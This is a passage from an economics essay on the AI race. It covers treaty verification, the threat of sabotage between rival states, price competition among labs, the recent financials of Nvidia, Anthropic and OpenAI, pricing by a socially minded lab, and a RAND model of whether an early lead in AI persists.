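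This is a good answer to anyone who is sure both that superintelligence would be decisive and that it would be easy to control. It doesn't settle which table is right, because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Their premises raise the danger, but it could still be too low to make holding back a best reply.

### Could either side trust the other?

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable even if both governments took the danger seriously. Nuclear treaties in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. But in a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to build some could threaten all the others. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly broke a treaty to stop AI work could gain a similar advantage.

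Katzke and Futerman answer that inspections would only have to provide enough confidence, and that the enormous data centres such a project needs are hard to hide. They accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate and inspectors would learn too many secrets. They think a ban on superintelligence alone would avoid these problems, because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI work.

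That reasoning draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on which weapons governments manage to control. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. The disagreement is about whether inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from a large commercial one. That looks difficult now because both would use the same kinds of chips. If inspectors can't tell them apart, a treaty might have to limit all the largest training runs, including commercial ones.

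### Attacking the leader

A country that is losing the race can speed up or seek a treaty, but if it believes a rival is close to permanent dominance, it may also try to wreck the rival's project with cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on data centres. Some strategists think this threat already restrains the great powers, because each expects the others to stop any bid for dominance. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

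A threat of sabotage would change the payoffs directly. At 5% danger, racing alone was worth 5. If a wrecked project and the fighting around it counted as −10, a one-in-three chance of sabotage would be enough to remove the temptation to race alone. For the threat to work, the rival would have to notice the project in time, be able to reach it, and expect any retaliation to stay limited.

Aschenbrenner expects rivals to have strong incentives to attack the leading project, which is one of his reasons for wanting a lead so large that they give up. Katzke and Futerman think such a lead would make an attack more likely. If spies can steal the leader's work, its rivals keep pace and the lead disappears. If they can't, the rivals face permanent defeat and might risk a limited war to avoid it. Rivals would feel safe enough to leave the project alone only if they still expected to win, which means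 a close race with no time for caution.

Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, leaders might still order an attack because they believe one could. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the possible defences into protecting the project, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance. Threatening retaliation does little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace. Protection weakens the strategy of mutual sabotage, because the owner of a data centre that no rival can damage is free to race.

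Kreps herself thinks a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one, because the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when each country has to guess what the other has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner made a similar argument about growth. Brundage replies that competition makes labs and governments cut corners, and he doubts that rivals under such pressure would be open with each other. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, whereas the national-security case combines speed with much tighter secrecy.

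## The view that there will be no single winner

Some people think AI will be a very large but fairly ordinary industry, in which several companies sell similar products and pass most of the value to users. They do not expect one country to pull ahead for good, as the national-security case assumes is possible, or one lab to take the prize, as most models of the race between labs assume. In the example of labs A and B, the winner kept 20 a year for 20 years. On this view, a rival with an equally good model would undercut the winner long before the 20 years were up.

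Nagle and Yue (2025) describe two opposing forecasts in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Some people fear a market of a few firms in which the winner takes most of the profit, while others expect open-weight models to turn AI into a commodity. Which forecast is right depends largely on how different the models are and how easily customers can switch between them.

### Two labs with the same model

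Suppose customers have 1,000 jobs a year for an AI model, and each job is worth 10 to them. Running the model costs 2 per job. Training it costs 3,000, and it is obsolete after a year. If only one company sells such a model, it can charge 10 per job and keep 5,000 after all its costs.

Now B trains an equally good model. If A charges 10, B can charge 9 and take every customer. A then charges 8, and the price keeps falling until it reaches 2, where a further cut would lose money on every job. The training cost doesn't stop the fall, because each lab has already spent the 3,000. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

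If A's model is better and makes each job worth 11, A can charge 3 while B charges 2. A earns only the difference in value between its model and the next best one.

| | Price | Lab A | Lab B | Users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | +5,000 | | 0 | +5,000 |
| Two equal labs | 2 | −3,000 | −3,000 | +8,000 | +2,000 |
| A slightly better | 3 | −2,000 | −3,000 | +8,000 | +3,000 |

In the last row, B sells nothing but still holds down A's price. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that cheap open-weight models similarly limit what the makers of closed models can charge, even if no customers switch to them.

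Competition makes users much better off here, but the total falls because society pays for training twice. The example slightly understates the benefits of competition because it assumes that every job is worth the same. In a real market, a lower price would also bring in customers whose jobs were worth 5 and who wouldn't pay 10.

Even if no lab wins, another company in the supply chain might, so users also need competition among the labs' suppliers. If both labs rent chips from one company, and it raises its charge by 3 per job, the price of a job rises from 2 to 5. The labs still earn nothing, and 3,000 a year moves from users to the chip company.

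### How close the real market comes

A lab would train the second model only if it did not expect these losses or had another reason to pay for it. According to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earns its money from advertising. They thought competition between the leading labs was "close to Bertrand", since many observers believed prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

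Later evidence fits that description less well. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales to businesses through Microsoft and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Closed models usually kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, but customers still used closed models for most of their work. No model was the favourite for every kind of work, and many buyers chose a cheaper model over the most capable one.

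*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that closed models from the four leading American labs had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026. Customers evidently switch when the saving is large enough. But OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market when Nagle and Yue studied it, and its users probably switch more readily than a bank or a hospital would.

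Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that customers buy a service, and the model is only part of it. They also pay for tools, reliable computing, security and a company to hold responsible when something fails. Switching to another model may mean rebuilding all the connections to the customer's own software. If switching costs a customer 3 per job and B charges 2, A's existing customers will stay at any price up to 5.

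Investors' reaction to a Chinese model, Kimi K3, fits this account. When Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 at prices not far below those of the best American models, shares in two other Chinese labs fell, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) by 35% and MiniMax by 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also make models but have many other businesses, hardly moved. Other news affected markets in the same few days, so the comparison is only suggestive. Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

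Taboga expects profits to move to whoever controls the scarce parts of the service, much as free software in the 1990s shifted profits towards support and infrastructure. That would hurt a company that sells only models, and users might gain less than the simple example suggests.

### Electricity or the atomic bomb

An early statement of this view is *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) by the blogger Scott Alexander. He asked who had won the races for electricity, cars and computers. Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, but their success didn't let any country dominate the others, and every developed country now has all three technologies.

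Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber than the atomic bomb. When the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had nothing like it, because nobody can build a slightly worse one that destroys half a city. When it built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy. He expected that a country two years behind in AI would likewise still have AI, only somewhat worse.

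He allowed one exception, a system that improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes enormous overnight. He doubted this would happen, because computing power was often the limit. He thought that if it did, nobody would have time to make the system safe, so hurrying towards it would be a mistake. He complained that people who want to win the race often treat AI as ordinary when someone raises its dangers and as decisive when someone suggests a delay. Katzke and Futerman later made a similar argument about superintelligence.

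Alexander's history is better evidence about countries than about companies. Ford had reason to hurry whether or not cars made America an empire. A technology can spread everywhere while a few firms collect most of the profit, and firms will race for that profit. His examples also don't cover a lead that lasts ten years and then disappears, which would be long enough to make its owner very rich.

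He also doubted that the winner's identity would matter much, even if AI did produce sudden, safe abundance. He thought almost any leader would have enough to let everyone live well. He admitted that this relies on the winner not being a sadist. It also relies on the winner choosing to share, which abundance makes easier but doesn't guarantee.

### A lead that customers can't use yet

A technology can be ordinary and still be important. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In November 2026 they restated their position with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than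 the speed at which models improve. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between a group that expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and a group that wants to protect existing institutions from disruption. In their medical example, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask how to make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

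If this view is right, a short lead in AI is worth less to a lab, because rivals may catch up before most customers have reorganised their work to use the better model. A short lead may also be worth less to society, depending on what delays the benefits. If a trial takes six years whenever it starts, a drug discovered six months sooner still reaches patients six months sooner. But if hospitals can run only a fixed number of trials and already have a queue, the drug waits longer for its trial. In that case, more money for trials would save more lives than faster AI.

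AI research may be an exception, because a lab can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Both are reasons to doubt that AI can already run a research programme alone, but it could greatly speed up a lab's work without doing so.

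### Why the number of labs might shrink

Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition in 2024 but doubted that it would last. Training a model is expensive and running it is comparatively cheap, so a lab with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and edit reports, which gives a lab that serves all of those markets an advantage over a firm that serves only one.

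Rising training costs strengthen this advantage. Suppose the labs' models differ enough for them to charge 8 per job instead of 2. On 1,000 jobs, they earn a combined 6,000 before training costs, which can support two labs that each spend 3,000 on training. If training then costs 9,000 per lab, the same market can't support even one. If the number of jobs also triples, it can support two again. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year, but they did not know whether the market would grow as fast.

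Many internet platforms, such as search engines and social networks, lost money for years until one or a few survived and earned monopoly profits. The hope of being the survivor gives AI firms a reason to accept losses now. AI lacks one of the strongest forces behind those monopolies, since a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when a friend joins. Users do supply data that can improve the next model, but Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a firm that is behind can benefit more from extra data than the leader, if each addition helps much less than the last.

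They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production. Google, for example, makes chips, trains models on them and puts the models into its office software. Such a company might charge a rival lab more for computing, or favour its own model over a better one. But integration can also lower prices for customers, because one company adds a single profit margin where two separate companies would each add their own.

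The strongest challenge to the no-winner view is that AI can speed up AI research. A lab with better models can use them to build the next ones sooner and pull further ahead. Korinek and Vipra note that this works only if further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. If a lead does grow this way, a rival that copies last year's model will fall further behind each year, so the comparisons with electricity or cars aren't much help.

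*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 review of the evidence by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a field with few firms but strong competition. The number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and their models usually kept that position for only a few months. The OECD was more worried about chips, cloud computing and data, where a few companies already control much of the supply. It also warned that a developer could offer its best models only to selected customers, giving them an advantage in their own markets.

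These findings support the view that no lab has won so far. They are weaker evidence that none will win, because a platform market looks much the same before one firm takes over.

### What a short lead is worth

Suppose A and B both sell at cost, and A releases a model worth 1 more per job three months before B does. During those months, A can charge 1 above cost on 250 jobs and earn 250. Users neither gain nor lose until B catches up, because they pay 1 more for a model worth 1 more. B loses nothing, because it made no profit on those jobs. A's 250 is therefore what its extra speed adds for society, and A will hurry only if hurrying costs less than that. Setting danger aside, very fierce price competition gives A the right incentive, because B has no profit for A to take.

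That changes if the customers stay. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models gain users rapidly and that their usage settles within weeks. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still did more than 90% of their work on one. Suppose half of A's new customers stay for another year at a price of 5, because moving would cost them 3 per job. If A had served the whole market, these customers would bring it 500 jobs that year and earn it another 1,500. A would now pay up to 1,750 for a head start that is still worth only 250 to society. The other 1,500 comes from users, or from B if B would otherwise have kept them.

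Each new model gives the labs another chance at such a prize. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Taboga mentions speculation that American labs hold back finished models to respond to rivals' releases, though no public evidence confirms it. If they do, competition affects when labs release models more than how soon they invent them, and it may leave less time for testing.

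A smaller prize should still make labs more careful. In the original example, with a prize of 400, A would accept up to a 37.5% added chance of catastrophe. If competition cut the prize to 120, A would accept at most 8.3%. That is still far above the 0.5% at which society starts to lose, so a smaller prize reduces the problem of shared danger but doesn't remove it.

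## Who has been paid so far

If competition keeps the labs' profits low, the value should go to users or to whoever sells the labs something scarce. So far, Nvidia, which sells chips, has done far better than any lab. In its latest quarter, its net profit was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Latest quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | For each $1 of revenue |
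|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | +$77.5 billion | +67 cents |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3 cents |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$13.5 billion | −$1.35 |

### Chips and data centres

Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026 that its revenue had doubled in a year. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was about 75%. Its net income, after all costs and taxes, was $65.3 billion.

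Much of this money did not come from people who use AI. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing, puts the company's sales to the largest cloud companies at $60.1 billion. Those cloud companies can pay for chips with money from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, and the labs that rent the chips pay partly with investors' money.

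Nvidia's margin also affects how much a race wastes. In the first example, Lab A spent 50 to arrive a year early. If all 50 had gone to a chip maker with Nvidia's margins, about 33 would have been operating profit, which is a transfer within society. The cost to society would have been about 17, and A's hurry would have left society 83 ahead instead of 50, before counting any danger. This assumes the chip maker can produce more chips. If it can't, A's chips come at the expense of another buyer, and society loses whatever that buyer would have done with them.

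The cloud companies are harder to classify, because they rent computing to the labs, resell their models and compete with the labs. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run.

Current profits are a poor guide to whether the data centres will pay off, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its working life. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips that last six years. Nvidia counts the whole $60 billion as revenue at once, while the buyer counts a cost of only $2.5 billion a quarter. For the first few years, both companies can report healthy profits even if the chips never earn back their price. The buyer's free cash flow, which is the cash it has left after paying for buildings and equipment, falls by the full $60 billion as soon as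 it pays.

### Two labs with very different accounts

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on computing bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under multi-year ones. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) puts that bill at $5 billion. Anthropic would have broken even if its suppliers had charged about 11% less for this computing.

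Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If someone lends $100 and the shares they could claim rise in value to $300, the company records a loss of $200, although it has paid out nothing. Such losses accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion that Anthropic lost in the first half of the year. The noteholders gained what Anthropic recorded as a loss, so the figure mostly measures how much some of its investors have made on paper. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

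OpenAI's losses come mostly from running the business. In the third quarter, its revenue grew by nearly half to $10 billion, while its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). That loss excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, which the table above includes, according to the Chinese news site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). Even excluding share pay, customers covered a little under half of OpenAI's costs, and investors covered the rest.

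Anthropic's filing and the figures OpenAI gave its investors also include an adjusted margin, which excludes pay in shares. Anthropic's version also excludes $2 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, while OpenAI's improved from −150% to −109%. The labs' margins differ partly because they have different customers. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, especially for coding, while OpenAI began with a chatbot for the public and only recently started to earn most of its revenue from businesses.

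These results don't show which lab, if either, will win a large prize later. A lab that loses money every year could be about to fail, or it could dominate the world economy in 2036. Anthropic's near break-even also doesn't mean that it is spending cautiously, because its commitments of $895 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### What users keep

Anthropic's filing contains one direct measure of value passing to users. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers would have bought the same amount at the old prices, they saved that $600 million, about 3.5% of what they paid Anthropic in the quarter. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to lower its own prices, as competition should do if no lab has a secure lead.

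The $600 million is a small part of consumer surplus. It leaves out what the work was worth to customers above the old prices, which no company's accounts record. A student who learns algebra from a free chatbot adds to the lab's costs but not to its revenue, apart from any advertising. OpenAI started showing advertisements in February 2026 and said in August that they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is small next to its losses, so for now investors are paying for much of what its users receive.

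Some of the money spent on racing isn't wasted, because when a lab sells below cost to win customers, the customers gain what the investors lose. The waste is what labs spend duplicating each other's work, and their accounts don't separate that from research each would have done anyway.

### What shareholders have bought

Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock exchange on 19 November 2026. In the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, investors bought about 980 million shares at $83 each, for roughly $81 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, calls it the largest IPO on record. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, values the company at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares at that price. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, so buyers in the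 offering had gained nearly $14 billion and the whole company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

Investors who pay that price are counting on Anthropic to make large profits in the future. Suppose they want a return of 10% a year, receive no dividends for ten years, and expect the company then to be worth 25 times its yearly profit. Anthropic would have to be worth about $4.5 trillion by 2036 and earn a profit of about $180 billion a year. Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. If Anthropic kept 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would need about $600 billion a year in revenue, nine times its present rate. Nordhaus estimated that past innovators captured only 2.2% of the value of their innovations. If Anthropic captured the same share, its products would have to be worth about $8 trillion a year to the world.

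The same price is consistent with a winner-take-all race. If investors saw only a one-in-five chance that Anthropic would win, and thought it would otherwise be worthless, the winner's profit would have to be about $900 billion a year to justify the price. A share price combines the size of the prize with the chance of winning it, so we can't tell from the price which of these futures investors expect. Investors also disagree widely about the company's value. On the first day, the shares traded as high as $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

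Few members of the public shared in the gains before the IPO. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The offering was only about 5% of the company, so individuals could get at most about 1% of the company. Staff did much better, and could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares, but at a price that already includes the hopes described above. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027.

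Shareholders also get little control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders on most matters, but they can sell their shares and benefit if the value rises.

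This matters for the race because many investors will own shares in several labs. In the example with the added danger, A gained 146 by hurrying, and B lost 200 as a result. Someone who owned both labs would have lost 54, and so would have preferred both to stay slow. Ordinary shareholders in that position couldn't make Anthropic slow down, though the founders or the trust's directors might.

OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, though it has since dropped the cap. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, after which OpenAI would put its mission first (Lehr and Restrepo 2025, *The Price of Intelligence*). Suppose such a cap had limited A's investors to 100 of the 400 prize. Hurrying raised A's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so it would have been worth 50 to them, exactly what it cost. Users would still have gained 100 from the earlier arrival.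 A cap therefore weakens investors' motive to race without reducing what the technology is worth to everyone else, and it costs investors nothing unless the lab wins a very large prize.

### How a lab that cared about users would set prices

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' income against the interests of other people it affects. Lehr and Restrepo work out how a lab with these aims should set its prices. Restrepo is on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. In their model, one lab has the only AI that can do the work of a given occupation.

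A lab that wants only profit follows Lerner's rule, a standard result in economics:

$$\frac{P - MC}{P} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

$P$ is the price, $MC$ is the cost of doing one more unit of work, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales that the lab loses when it raises the price by 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is 3, a third of the price is profit over running cost, so work that costs 50 sells for 75. A lab that aims for more than profit multiplies the right-hand side by a number $\mathcal{M}$. Concern for total welfare lowers $\mathcal{M}$ below 1 and brings the price closer to cost. Concern for workers raises $\mathcal{M}$, so that AI spreads more slowly while workers find other jobs.

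Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI does the work at half the cost of a person. A profit-seeking lab charges about 32% more than its running cost at first, while workers still compete with it, and 50% more once they have moved to other jobs. A lab that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for society charges about 15% more at first and 20% more later. If that lab also wants to avoid disrupting the labour market and to favour poorer households, its initial markup is 33% for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15% for AI that replaces well-paid ones.

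Helping poorer households has little effect on these prices. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, but on average they live in households at the 42nd percentile of the income distribution. Many of the poorest households have no earnings from work, so cheaper products would help them but protecting jobs doesn't.

Under the same assumptions, the table shows how the long-run gains are divided in an occupation that people used to do for $100 in wages. It leaves out what the displaced workers lose.

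| Lab's policy | Price of the same work | Users gain | Lab's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $75 | $39 | $59 | $98 |
| Give up $1 of profit for $2 of value | $60 | $89 | $46 | $135 |
| Charge only running costs | $50 | $150 | $0 | $150 |

If the lab lowers its price from $75 to $60, it gives up $13 and users gain $50. Users gain that much because they buy nearly twice as much work at the lower price. On these numbers, Lehr and Restrepo have a good case that a socially minded monopolist should make little use of its market power. They also argue against taxing AI to protect workers, since a monopolist's high price already slows adoption at users' expense.

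The argument is harder to apply to a lab in a race. The economic model has no training costs, so the lab can afford to keep its price low forever. A real lab has to fund its next AI model from the margin on its current one or raise more money from investors. If a generous lab falls behind a less generous one, users may get the low price for only a year or two. The economic model also leaves out catastrophes, which would give a cautious lab another reason to restrict what it sells.

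### When buying AI makes a country poorer

Lehr and Restrepo include the lab's profit in their total, whoever receives it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) instead look at a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist, so the profit goes abroad.

In the model, a country has two kinds of business, both selling only to people at home. One provides services and employs both skilled and less skilled workers. The other consists of many firms with slightly different products, and those that adopt AI no longer need less skilled workers. These workers move into services and push down wages there.

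The supplier can charge a usage fee, which is a price for each unit of work, such as each million words a lab's model produces. It can also charge an access fee, which is a fixed sum for using the AI at all, such as a minimum yearly contract. Usage fees raise the cost of every product, while access fees reduce the number of firms that can cover their fixed costs, so people have fewer products to choose from.

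Both fees have a limit, because firms can refuse to adopt. Let $m$ be a firm's cost per unit with AI, including the usage fee, and $m'$ its cost per unit by the old method at current wages. Every firm also pays its own government a licence fee $F$, which the government hands back to households, and firms that adopt AI pay the supplier an access fee $\phi$. Firms adopt as long as

$$\frac{m}{m'} \le \left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

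where $\sigma$ measures how readily customers switch between products. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier, and find that a monopolist typically charges right up to it.

A simplified version of the model shows how the country can lose. Suppose $\sigma$ is 3, people spend half their income on these products, and all displaced workers find other jobs at their old wage. Each figure in the table is relative to a value of 100 without AI.

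| | Cost per unit | Number of firms | National income | Standard of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheap AI that halves costs, no access fee | 50 | 100 | 100 | 141 |
| Highest usage fee, no access fee | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Access fee equal to the licence fee, plus the highest usage fee firms will then accept | 71 | 45 | 91 | 89 |

With the highest usage fee alone, the supplier takes the entire gain and the country is no better off. With both fees, each unit costs 29% less to make and everyone still has a job, but people are 11% worse off. More than half the firms have closed, and households have lost much of the licence income. No firm can do better by refusing AI, because its rivals' unit costs would be 29% lower.

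In the full model, displaced workers earn less in their new jobs, and they may lose again if the price of AI rises. Normally, when a machine becomes more expensive, some firms go back to hiring the workers it replaced. In this model, a firm either uses AI or doesn't, so a small price rise makes products more expensive without bringing back any jobs. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm", but it isn't certain. If services need skilled and less skilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI price can even help the less skilled.

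No lab today has a monopoly, since rivals and open-weight models limit what each can charge. Nvidia, with its 75% gross margin, comes closer. A country that rents AI from any lab using Nvidia's chips indirectly pays part of that margin, which competition between labs does not reduce.

A government that wants to keep more of the gain has to limit both fees, because the supplier would respond to a limit on one by raising the other. Athey and Scott Morton favour doing this and helping displaced workers into jobs such as teaching and nursing. They note that their foreign supplier could also represent a domestic company whose profits reach few people. An American who owns no AI shares pays the fees and receives none of the profit, much like someone in an importing country. Unlike the importing country's government, the US government can tax that profit, although Athey and Scott Morton warn that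 concentrated ownership may give the owners enough political power to make this difficult.

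## Whether an early lead lasts

In the example of labs A and B, the prize was 400 because the winner kept its lead for 20 years. If the loser caught up after eight months and competition then removed the profit, the prize would be about 13, and neither lab would spend 50 to win it. The case for making sure the right country wins also depends on how long a lead lasts.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when a lead shrinks and when it helps the leader pull further ahead. Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, compares a leading bloc of countries with a following one, rather than two companies.

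### Gaps that feed each other

The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology ($x$), in how widely its economy uses AI ($z$), in hardware such as chips and data centres ($h$), and in income ($y$). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 1.39 means four times as much. At first the leader gets an extra push in technology, use and hardware, for between three months and two years. Once that fades, the gaps change each year by

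$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z, h)$$

$$\dot{z} = \lambda_z z + \rho x - \tau \max(z - h, 0)$$

$$\dot{h} = \lambda_h h + \mu y$$

A negative $\lambda$ means a gap closes by itself, because rivals copy or build. The other terms link the gaps. Wide use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, better technology spreads faster, and a richer bloc can buy more hardware. The $\tau$ term slows the spread of AI when there isn't enough hardware to run it.

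Income depends on technology, use and a fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories ($k$):

$$y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)$$

If investors respond quickly, $k$ soon equals $x + z$, and so does $y$. If they respond slowly, the income gap takes longer to open. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the outcome but doesn't change it. The lead then shrinks if

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_x \lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

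Suppose the gaps in technology and use are equal, and the follower closes 20% of each one a year. If each gap also adds 10% of its own size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year, and a leader who starts twice as rich as the follower is only 1.4 times as rich after seven years. If each gap adds 30% instead, both grow by 10% a year. The twofold lead then becomes fourfold after seven years and about sixteenfold after 14, even though the follower copies as fast as before.

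A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it doesn't always help the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on chips. With fast investment, the lead then grows if $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, the leader's better AI also speeds up its research by more than copying helps its rival. In the parameter ranges Sytsma uses, this effect alone makes the lead grow.

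### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges.

| | What it measures | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_x$ | Growth of the technology gap by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates of automated AI research |
| $\lambda_z$ | The same for use | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| $\lambda_h$ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
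| $\beta$, $\rho$ | How strongly use and technology feed each other | 0 to 1 | None |
| $\mu$ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Cloud spending today; wartime mobilisation |
| $\tau$ | How tightly hardware limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |

In about half of 4,000 simulation runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. The share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. The lead shrank in about 21% of runs. In the other 28%, it was growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader was about 30% richer on average.

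These shares depend heavily on the range for $\lambda_x$, so they are not probabilities. An even draw between −0.30 and 0.50 is positive about 62% of the time. Nearly four in five runs with a positive $\lambda_x$ should have reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the rest. Of the 2,024 runs that reached that gap, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$, 80 depended on reinvesting income in hardware, and only two depended on use and technology improving each other.

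The top of that range comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that better software doubles AI's effective computing power every six months, and supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast. If half of that progress matters to the economy and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, it gains about 0.5 a year on its rival. However, the model treats this number as a lead that grows by 50% a year, rather than by a fixed 0.5. If the gain were fixed and copying closed 20% of the gap each year, the lead would last but level off at 2.5, with the leader's technology about 12 times as productive as the follower's.

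Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. "Denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research, while "containment" keeps its AI out of other countries' markets. The table covers the runs that would have reached a hundredfold gap without a response. The typical times come from Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

| | $\lambda_x$ positive | $\lambda_x$ negative |
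|---|---|---|
| Typical time to a hundredfold gap | 10 years | 14.5 years |
| Weak denial prevents it | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial prevents it | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial prevents it | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment prevents it | 1% | 19% |

Even strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06, so a technology gap that was growing by 30% a year still grows by 24%. Acting earlier helps, but the strongest policy in these runs prevents only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. Both policies hold the leader back. Sytsma didn't test a follower that copies faster or invests more.

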